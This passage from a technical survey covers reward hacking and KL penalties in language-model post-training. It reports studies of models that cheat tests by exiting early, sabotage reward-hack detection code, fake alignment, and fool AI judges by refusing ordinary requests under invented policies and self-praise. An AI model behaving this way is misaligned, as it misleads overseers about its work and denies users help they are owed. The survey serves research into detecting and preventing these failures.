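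A reward model can pick up a serious bias from a tiny part of its data. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained one on the follow-up messages of ChatGPT users instead of paid comparisons. Some users complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, and the paper found and corrected 572 such complaints among about 186,000 examples. Without that correction, the reward model correctly preferred refusals on sensitive prompts only 28.5% of the time, compared with 90.4% with it. The corrected version worked well in online DPO. A policy trained against the uncorrected reward model would probably have learned to refuse less.

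### Retraining the reward model each round

Online DPO samples responses from the current policy, but the reward model can still become outdated, because it was trained on comparisons that people made before the policy changed. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model on them, optimize the policy again, and repeat. Each round should correct the reward model's errors that the policy exploited in the previous round.

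Until *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) followed this process for four rounds, it was unclear whether the process ends overoptimization or only postpones it. The experiments used AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and tools for simulating human feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labelers, comparing pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions.

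Overoptimization shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward fell sharply below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at large distances, and the proxy and gold rewards were much closer. Improvement slowed after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth with every recipe tested.

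The training method made a large difference. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, though this takes more compute each round. Averaging several reward models did no better than using the latest one, at least when the models were small. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was safest. Policies that continued from the previous round often could not recover from overoptimization, even with a better reward model.

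This is the main evidence that a cycle of this kind can converge. However, the process converged toward the 7-billion-parameter gold model, which is only a proxy for people's judgment and, unlike a group of human labelers, applied the same standard in every round. Four rounds are also too few to tell whether the remaining overoptimization would eventually disappear or level off. The policy was very small and may have been bad at finding exploits. A stronger policy might keep finding new ones as fast as retraining removes the old ones, although the larger reward models in the experiment (160 million parameters) did help.

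### Verifiable rewards and imperfect checks

For some tasks, mainly in math and programming, developers can avoid learned rewards by using verifiable ones. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described such rule-based rewards as resistant to manipulation. A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning without neural reward models because policies hacked them during large-scale reinforcement learning. DAPO, another training method from 2025, also dropped the reward model.

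DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and training compares each response's reward with the group's average. In a simple version, the training signal for response $i$ is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g.$$

If two of eight answers are correct, and correct answers earn 1 while wrong ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.25. The correct answers get a signal of +0.75 and become more likely, while the wrong ones get −0.25 and become less likely.

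Developers can train against verifiable rewards for much longer than against preference models before quality suffers. But a check measures only what its author wrote it to measure. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) collects examples from earlier work: test suites that accept programs able to pass only the visible tests, and answer checks that reward a correct result reached by invalid reasoning. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a check that tested only whether a response labeled the given examples correctly, so a policy could pass without finding the general rule.

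Researchers usually infer this kind of hacking from a separate benchmark, since nobody knows the true reward of each response. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoided this problem by starting with an exact check. The researchers built seven degraded versions, each of which broke one stage of the check, and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against them while the exact check scored every response. This let them track, step by step, how the proxy reward diverged from the true reward. Training on one overly lenient check led to a lower true reward than training on the exact check in every repeat of the experiment, and a second lenient check lowered it further.

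### Which errors training amplifies

Studies disagree about how much an imperfect check matters. In some, noise in up to 20% of verdicts made almost no difference, and the wrong answers the check accepted were ones the model had given before training. In others, reinforcement learning made a rare hack common. Li and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on whether the check makes the same mistake on many prompts.

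In the formula behind DPO, the best KL-penalized policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them. Two responses that both pass the check earn the same reward, so training multiplies both by the same factor and their ratio doesn't change. Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.30 and gives 0.10 to a wrong answer that the check accepts, so a quarter of the accepted answers are wrong. With a weak KL penalty (a small $\beta$), training moves nearly all the probability onto these two answers. Accuracy rises from 0.30 to about 0.75, but a quarter of the accepted answers are still wrong. In theory, then, the policy's reward hacking comes from the reference model.

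Real training takes small steps, and the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt. When the check rejects a wrong answer on one prompt, training makes that answer less likely there and somewhat less likely on prompts where the check would have accepted it. If the check accepts the answer on most prompts, training also makes it more likely on prompts where the check would reject it.

Li and colleagues tested this on a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. It had about 100,000 parameters and did 64 single-digit multiplications. The check accepted one wrong answer to each problem, and the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. After training, the share averaged 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one problem and 16% when a single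 wrong answer worked on all 64. In the second case, the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, and half ended below the starting point. The contrast was much clearer with GRPO, where the share fell by about 10 points in the first case and rose by 66 in the second. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, the pattern disappeared.

In the case where training would have suppressed the hack, raising the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.3 kept the hack at its original level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model's mixture of right and wrong accepted answers, which helps only if further training would make that mixture worse.

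The researchers also compared two repairs to a faulty check that removed the same number of errors. Accuracy was 98.7% after removing the error that all problems shared, but 90.9% after removing the scattered errors. With a larger learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The reward from the check was at least 97% in every case, so a developer watching the training reward would not have noticed the loss of accuracy.

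These results come from a toy model with planted errors, and the direction of some effects depended on the learning rate. Li and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis about language models, which seems appropriately cautious. Developers can still use it to look for wrong answers that pass the check and that the model already tends to give on many prompts.

### Reward hacking in production training

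When a model learns to cheat the checks that score its tasks, the effects can spread beyond those tasks. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used synthetic documents or prompts to tell a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable. One hack made a program exit early with a code that signaled success, so the tests seemed to have passed.

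The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, and pretend to be aligned, though nobody had rewarded it for any of this. When the researchers asked it, as a coding agent, to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of cases.

The researchers then applied ordinary RLHF safety training, using chat-like prompts. Afterward the model behaved well in chat-style evaluations, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and takes actions over many steps. This is a case of relocation, because the safety training fixed the behavior only in the setting it covered. A developer who tested the model only by chatting with it would have concluded that the problem was gone.

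Three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during reinforcement learning that hacking is acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still hacked in over 99% of cases, but its misalignment in other settings fell by 75% to 90%. The likely reason is that cheating against instructions also teaches a model to be the kind of system that breaks rules, while cheating with permission doesn't.

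Inoculation prompting stops reward hacking from leading to wider misbehavior, and Anthropic has started using it in its own training. It does not stop the hacking, so developers still need better checks if they want code that works. The model in the experiment also had help finding the hacks, so the experiment is better evidence about the effects of reward hacking than about how often it happens.

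### AI judges for tasks without an answer key

No program can check whether a short story is moving or whether advice to a grieving person is kind. DeepSeek kept using learned rewards for such tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, reports that DeepSeek-V3's training used a reward model for creative writing and that R1's last stage added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety. By that stage, training with rule-based rewards had already established R1's reasoning.

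Many developers now use a language model as the judge, often with a rubric they write for each prompt. The judge decides which of the rubric's criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This makes the reward easier to inspect, but a policy can exploit it with templates. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies "well-organized" whatever the content. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that earlier researchers had seen policies write long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus the judge's biases plus noise. In this model, hacking occurs when training raises the bias term instead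 of the true reward.

A more capable judge might have smaller biases. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) compared judges that give a score immediately with judges that reason first. The gold judge, a large open model called gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores, then trained policies against the smaller judges.

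Policies hacked every non-reasoning judge, from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. Most reached the maximum score from the judge they trained against, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall, but neither adding a KL penalty nor giving the judge a rubric written by the gold judge prevented it.

With reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly. This looked like success until the researchers read the responses. They looked most closely at a Llama-3.1-8B policy, which had learned to refuse ordinary requests. Asked for a 350-word essay about habits worth changing, it refused, citing a platform policy against writing essays. It then added text that seemed to mark the end of its response, an assessment praising the refusal, and an invented policy banning what the user had asked for. The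 researchers found this strategy in all of the more than 100 responses they inspected. The gold judge kept scoring such responses highly after they rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick.

The strategy also fooled a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares responses with a baseline model's, this policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. A variant trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses came close to OpenAI's o3 on both creative writing and difficult prompts.

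| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High, through deception |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High, through deception |

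The outcome of training depended on whether the small judge had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. How often the two agreed on ordinary responses did not predict it. One plausible reading is that copying the reasoning also copied the gold judge's blind spots, so that a response which fooled one fooled the other. The measure meant to detect the flaw would then have shared it. If Liu and colleagues had relied on the scores alone, they would have reported that reasoning judges solve reward hacking.

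### Writing new penalties during training

If any fixed judge has exploitable errors, another option is to keep changing the reward while the policy trains. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, introduced a method of this kind called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model then checks every response against the list, and the reward becomes

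$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties triggered}).$$

A penalty drops off the list once the policy stops triggering it.

Tests of the method covered counseling and creative writing and ran for 200 training steps. With the reward model alone, the policy began about 60% of its counseling replies with "Okay" and used the word "galactic" in almost all of its stories, whatever the prompt. These habits even spread to its reasoning, which the reward model never scored.

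| Benchmark | Training | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling (MindEval) | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling (MindEval) | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing (EQ-Bench) | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing (EQ-Bench) | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties helped on both tasks. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the counseling benchmark, which is a reason for caution, but the gap between the final scores was even larger with a different grader, Kimi-K3 (4.06 against 3.54).

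This method seems to automate the cycle rather than end it. With penalties, scores still fell from their peak, by a bit over a third as much as they did without them. The most common habits persisted at low rates, and the list of penalties tended to grow. The method can respond only to habits that have already appeared in several responses and that the model reading those responses identifies as bad. It might therefore miss an exploit like the invented policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Automation is still useful, because a flaw that would otherwise spread for the rest of a training run may now last only a few steps.

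Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model permanently. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs that favored responses without the habits the method had found in counseling, then retrained the reward model. A policy trained against the new version hacked it too, mostly in different ways. This may not contradict the convergence that Wolf and colleagues found, because their gold model judged fresh responses in every round, whereas Baldo and colleagues retrained only once. Baldo and colleagues also required the preferred responses to score well with the old reward model, so any bias they had not yet discovered could carry over into the new data.

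Other researchers try to prevent hacking before it starts or to make it less rewarding. *Rubric Dropout* proposes hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a template written for particular criteria earns reward less reliably. *RubricArmor* (2026) criticizes rubrics that change during training for responding only to what the policy has already done. It proposes simulating a policy's attempts to exploit a rubric and repairing the weak points before training begins. This could catch some hacks earlier, as long as the simulated policy finds the same exploits as the real one.

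## The KL penalty, added, dropped and restored

Each penalty in Baldo and colleagues' method targets one unwanted behavior, while the KL penalty discourages any movement away from the reference model, harmful or not. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the KL penalty's main purpose in RLHF as keeping the policy where the reward model's errors can do only limited damage.

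The KL penalty was a standard part of RLHF, but several teams dropped it in 2025 when they trained reasoning models. Researchers have since restored it in altered forms or proposed replacements.

### A worked example

As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. An ordinary answer has a probability of 0.90 under the reference model and a reward of 0. A good answer has a probability of 0.099 and a reward of 1. The third response is an exploit, a worthless text that has a probability of 0.001 and that the reward model wrongly scores at 10.

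If $\beta$ is 1, the exponential factors are 1, about 2.7 and about 22,000. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.90, 0.27 and 22.0. Dividing each product by the total, 23.2, gives the best policy's probabilities.

| | Ordinary | Good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 87.5% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| $\beta = 2$ | 74.3% | 13.5% | 12.2% |
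| $\beta = 1$ | 3.9% | 1.2% | 95.0% |

With $\beta$ at 5, the penalty keeps the exploit's probability under 1%, but the good answer's probability barely rises. With $\beta$ at 1, the exploit dominates. No value of $\beta$ gets the good answer above 14%. Without the exploit, a $\beta$ of 0.2 would raise the good answer to about 94%.

The penalty doesn't distinguish good answers from exploits, because it depends only on how rare each response was under the reference model. It also grows slowly with rarity. Making a response with reference probability $q$ nearly certain adds a penalty of about $\ln(1/q)$ nats, which is 6.9 for this exploit. The penalty for an exploit ten times as rare would be 9.2, so a slightly larger scoring error would offset the increase.

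### An early test of the penalty

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, with KL penalties of several strengths. They found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to that point, but at any given distance its responses were no better than those of a policy trained without the penalty.

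The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, which means ending a training run before quality falls. It also raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Even in their runs without a penalty, PPO's own limit on each update slowed the drift from the starting point. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, though they could not explain why.

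The same experiments cast some doubt on KL divergence as a measure of how much a policy has been optimized against its reward. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The resulting divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is only 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000. Reinforcement learning produced a far larger divergence for a comparable amount of optimization. A policy can also diverge greatly in ways unrelated to the reward, or change its behavior substantially while the divergence stays small.

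### How large the reward errors can get

Kwa and colleagues asked when a KL penalty can guarantee good results despite errors in the reward. They treat the reward as the sum of a response's true value and an error. The answer depends on how common very large errors are. In a light-tailed distribution, such as people's heights, the probability of an extreme value falls at least exponentially as the value grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as personal wealth, it falls more slowly, and a few extreme cases can dominate the average.

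Suppose the reference model writes a response with an error above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A policy that raises this probability to $1/t$ gains at least about one point of average reward, because each of those responses earns $t$ points or more. Its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.006 nats if $t$ is 1,000 and about 0.00001 nats if $t$ is a million. As $t$ grows, the divergence shrinks toward zero while the gain stays the same. With a light tail, where the probability of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, raising it to $1/t$ would produce a divergence of about 0.99 nats at $t = 1{,}000$, and the divergence would not shrink as $t$ grew.

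Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target reward and any KL limit, however small, some policy meets both. That policy's responses may be no better than the reference model's, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. If the reward's errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the penalty raises the true value of the best policy without limit, as long as true value has no upper bound.

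The reassuring result assumes independence, which seems to fail in practice, as the paper acknowledges, so it is less secure than the heavy-tail theorem. But that theorem shows only that bad policies exist. Training may not find them, and a reward with an upper limit rules them out, so a check that returns 0 or 1 can't cause this particular failure.

They then tested two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous plot of Starling's scores on random tokens. They also searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence, while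 raising the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point.

This is moderately reassuring about catastrophic Goodhart, at least for two fairly small reward models. It is little reassurance about ordinary reward hacking, which can happen without a heavy tail. The exploit in the three-response example has a finite reward and still gets 95% of the probability at $\beta = 1$. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

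### Removal from reasoning models

By early 2025, many developers were training models on math and programming problems with verifiable rewards. This training didn't use a reward model, so the trained model didn't have to stay close to the reference model to keep the rewards accurate, and the KL penalty slowed learning. In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong released *DAPO*, an open training system without the penalty. They argued that RLHF aims to align a model without moving it far from where it began, but a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move a long way, so the restriction was "not necessary".

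Their system scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, starting from a model with 32 billion parameters. Ordinary GRPO, which includes a KL penalty, reached 30%. But in their step-by-step account of the improvement, they attribute all 20 points to other changes, such as skipping prompts that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong. They gave a fairly good argument for removing the penalty, but the account has no entry for that change, and the published results did not test it separately.

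The developers of the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped the KL penalty when training on tasks with rule-based rewards, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026).

The argument for removing the KL penalty covers only one of its effects. Staying close to the reference model also preserves skills that the reward doesn't measure, and preserving them matters just as much when the reward is exact.

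*APO* (Hong, Guo et al., 2025) compared training with and without the KL penalty, using GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and scored higher on visual math problems at most points in training, but its score later began to fall while the penalized model's kept rising steadily. The unpenalized model also did worse on general benchmarks and fluctuated more in performance. Hong and colleagues think it was gradually forgetting what it knew before reinforcement learning. One small model is limited evidence, but the results are what one would expect if the penalty had been protecting old skills.

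Their remedy was to vary the penalty by problem. If a share $d$ of the policy's attempts at a problem are wrong, they multiply $\beta$ for the correct attempts by

$$f(d) = 1 - e^{e(d-1)}.$$

When half the attempts fail, the KL penalty keeps about 74% of its strength. When seven of eight fail, it keeps about 29%, so the policy has more freedom to learn from a rare success on a problem that the reference model finds hard. Weakening the KL penalty this way and adding a penalty for long wrong answers together raised the model's score on the visual math problems from 57.8 to 66.2, and also raised its scores on two general benchmarks.

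### Resetting the reference model

Another way to loosen the penalty without dropping it is to periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did with DPO. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves between replacements, but not how far it moves in total.

In theory, resets shouldn't help against reward hacking. Each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so the best policy after $i$ rounds is the same as after one round with a penalty of $\beta/i$. In the three-response example, five rounds at $\beta = 5$ give the same policy as one round at $\beta = 1$, where the exploit has a probability of 95%.

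Resets helped in practice when Ackermann and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. They raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, above the 68.5% of a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained without resets. A small Qwen model improved from 54.1% to 70.2%, while a larger one stayed at about 82%. Lowering $\beta$ alone did not match these results at any value they tried. The benefit probably comes from the path that training takes, if the final optimum doesn't explain it.

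Ackermann and colleagues propose that resets keep the policy out of regions where the reward is high but fragile. In each round, the reward rose quickly and then leveled off. If training continued past that point, the policy settled into a region where small changes to its parameters made little difference to the reward, and the reward model's error on the policy's own responses fell. The next round began with a more accurate reward model. Resets did little for DPO in the same experiments, and they suspect this is because DPO has no separate reward model with fragile peaks to avoid.

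Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a different reason to reset. They prove that a policy's probability of writing the best response can fall almost to zero during training while the average reward keeps rising. In basic policy-gradient training, a response is reinforced in proportion to how often the policy already writes it, so a common and fairly good answer can crowd out a less common, better one. In their example, the reference model writes the best response at least one time in six, yet a policy trained from it can take exponentially many steps to recover that response.

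A KL penalty toward the original model doesn't keep the best response from becoming rare. The penalty must be weak for the policy to get close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the best response has almost disappeared. If the reference model is reset to the current policy after each round, the penalty can be strong, because each round needs to improve the policy only a little. The policy then improves while the best response is still common, and the next round starts from that improved policy.

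Huang and colleagues built their example to make ordinary training fail, so it doesn't tell us how often this happens to real models. Their theory also takes the reward as given, and a method that reliably finds the highest-scoring response doesn't help if that response is an exploit. The evidence that resets reduce reward hacking comes from Ackermann and colleagues' experiments.

### Penalizing fragile rewards

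Ackermann and colleagues went on to replace the KL penalty altogether. If hacked rewards tend to be fragile, training can penalize fragility directly. Their method, gradient regularization, maximizes

$$J(\pi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J(\pi) \rVert^2,$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $\nabla J$ is its gradient (how quickly the reward changes as each parameter changes), and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Suppose a judge gives a high score to a wrong answer, but only if the answer contains a certain odd arrangement of brackets. Slightly different formatting loses the reward, so the reward is steep around that answer. A correct answer should keep its reward when the policy words it a little differently.

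The method needs a second gradient at slightly shifted parameters. Computing it raised the time for one update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little when generating the responses takes over seven seconds.

They tested it on grade-school math problems with two kinds of reward. The first combined an exact check of the answer with a reward for correct formatting. The second replaced the exact check with a small language model that was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5.

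| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Exact check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| AI judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

These results largely explain why people disagreed about the KL penalty. With the exact check, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and didn't help the larger one, so the teams that dropped it had good reason to. With the AI judge, training without a penalty cut the larger model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%, while the judge's scores went up because the policy had learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL penalty prevented this collapse. A developer who dropped the penalty because of results with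 exact checks, and then added an AI judge, would have brought back the flaw the penalty was meant to contain.

Gradient regularization did best in all four cases and also in ordinary RLHF for general instructions, where a 3-billion-parameter policy won 44.2% of comparisons with no penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the training preferences and also judged these comparisons, so part of the gain may come from fitting that model's judgments more closely. The advantage was largest when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate reward model, reference resets did slightly better.

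The main theoretical worry, which Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge, is that their method could encourage hacking when a reward is wrong but not fragile. They did not see this happen and know of no such reward. A general preference for long answers seems like a plausible example, though, since a long answer stays long after small changes to its wording. The experiments also used policies of at most 3 billion parameters, so it's too early to say that the method can replace the KL penalty in large training runs.

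### The dispute over diversity

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike. This may not show up in its accuracy, but it makes repeated attempts less useful and gives users fewer alternatives. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether the KL penalty helps.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents total collapse. With the penalty, the best policy is the reference model's probabilities multiplied by positive numbers, so any response that was possible before training is still possible afterward. This is a weak guarantee, since a response with a probability of one in a billion still counts as possible. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) focuses on the objective, arguing that maximizing average reward pushes the policy toward a few outcomes. The KL penalty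 only counteracts that push, so it needs careful tuning. The paper proposes instead dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes rare successes worth more.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, tested the penalty on a small transformer that had to find routes through a network of 100 points. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems but kept losing diversity afterwards, until it produced only one route for each pair of points. Further training then lowered its accuracy on new problems. With a penalty, it kept many routes, but its training accuracy stayed below 100%. Increasing the penalty's weight, $\beta$, preserved more diversity but reduced accuracy.

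Whether the KL penalty is worthwhile depends on how capable the reference model is. If the reference model gives a valid step a low probability, the penalty keeps that probability from vanishing but also from growing much. The penalty therefore preserves useful alternatives when the reference model is capable, but mostly preserves mistakes when it is weak.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, blame the direction of the penalty. The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which averages over the policy's responses. The forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference model's responses. Suppose the reference model uses two methods equally often and the policy uses one of them 99% of the time. The reverse divergence is about 0.64 nats and the forward divergence is 1.61.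 As the policy's use of the other method falls to zero, the forward divergence grows without limit but the reverse divergence levels off at 0.69, so the usual penalty for losing a method stays modest.

To see whether this matters in practice, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries, then tested it on the same kind of task, on a different set of database questions, and on math. When the model gets several attempts per problem, its score is the share of problems it solves at least once.

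| Training | Same task, one attempt | Same task, 16 attempts | Other databases, 16 attempts | Math, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO without KL | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

Every kind of training improved the first attempt and lowered the 16-attempt score on the same task. Reverse KL preserved somewhat more diversity on that task than training without a penalty, but it did worst of all on math. Forward KL kept the model's math ability intact. However, in the forward version, Li and colleagues also applied the penalty only to problems the model could already solve reliably, and they trained on correct answers the reference model had written. Some of the benefit may therefore come from practicing old solutions, regardless of which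 divergence is used.

Li and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01 for reverse KL, because above 0.02 the model learned no better than with DAPO. Their results therefore reflect a weak penalty, which leaves the policy plenty of room to narrow.

In October 2026, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues published a direct test of the KL penalty at several strengths in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. They built problems with many correct solutions, such as coloring a graph, and a program that identifies which solution a model has found. They measured diversity as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. Reinforcement learning lowered diversity in 14 of 15 comparisons with a 3-billion-parameter model.

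Adding a KL penalty to the training of a smaller model and increasing $\beta$ preserved more of the model's diversity but usually lowered its accuracy. An alternative, replay, stores one example of each correct solution found during training and trains the model on all of them equally often. On average over three kinds of problem, replay gave higher accuracy at the same level of diversity. But the KL penalty did better on two of the three, because the reference model already produced a wide range of solutions to those problems.

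Most of these findings are compatible. A KL penalty can preserve only the diversity that the reference model has, and that diversity is useful only if many of the reference model's answers are right. The penalty also has to be strong enough to act before the alternatives disappear, which usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Reverse KL preserves diversity mainly on prompts like those in training, and does little to protect skills that the training prompts never use. Dependence on the reference model could become more limiting, since the strongest models already have little diversity to preserve. On graph-coloring problems with many solutions, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly every time but gave an average of only 1.16 different colorings in eight attempts.

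### Penalties with the wrong gradient

Some of the disagreement may arise because many training programs don't compute the KL penalty that their users think they are using. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, December 2025) compared the common versions of the penalty and found that most of them push the policy in a direction that differs from the penalty's true gradient.

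Two popular estimators, K1 and K3, use sampled responses to approximate the divergence. For a response $y$, let $\rho = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$. K1 is the log ratio, $-\ln \rho$. K3 is $\rho - 1 - \ln \rho$, which is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. In the two-response example from the start, where the policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference model gives each 0.5, K1 is 0.59 for A and −1.61 for B. K3 is 0.14 for A and 2.39 for B. Both average 0.37 nats over the policy's responses, which is the correct divergence.

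The problem arises when training uses the estimate to update the policy. Changing the parameters affects the average estimate in two ways, by changing the estimate for each response and by changing how often the policy writes each response. If developers subtract the estimate from the reward, training accounts only for the change in how often responses appear. If they add it to the loss, training accounts only for the change in the estimate for each response. Of the four cases, only K1 in the reward gives the correct update on average, because the part it leaves out averages to zero.

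The table shows this for the two-response example. The gradient is the slope of the penalty with respect to A's score (its logit). The correct value is 0.20, and a positive value pushes A's probability back down toward the reference model's 0.5.

| Version | Gradient in the example | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.20 | Stable, best scores |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable in several runs |
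| K3 in the loss | 0.40 | Stable, lower scores |
| K3 in the reward | −0.20 | Partial or complete collapse |

K1 in the loss has no effect on average and adds noise, so it doesn't work as a penalty. K3 in the reward has the wrong sign here, so it pushes the policy further from the reference model. This fits the collapses that Shah and colleagues saw at every strength they tried. K3 in the loss, the version that GRPO made popular, does pull the policy toward the reference model, but its gradient is that of a forward KL penalty on each token, not the reverse KL penalty in the formula.

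Shah and colleagues trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on math problems with each version. For the Qwen model with $\beta$ at 0.05, K1 in the reward beat GRPO's version by a relative 6% on math and 19% on college science questions, which were not in the training data. For the Llama model, the gains were 16% on math and 4% on science. Smaller values of $\beta$ still gave higher scores with both versions, so the penalty lowers scores even when its gradient is correct.

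They also found that the penalty can stabilize training, a use that has little to do with reward hacking. In large training runs, one group of machines often generates responses with a slightly outdated copy of the policy while another group updates the policy. Training this way could become unstable without a penalty, and both K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss stabilized it.

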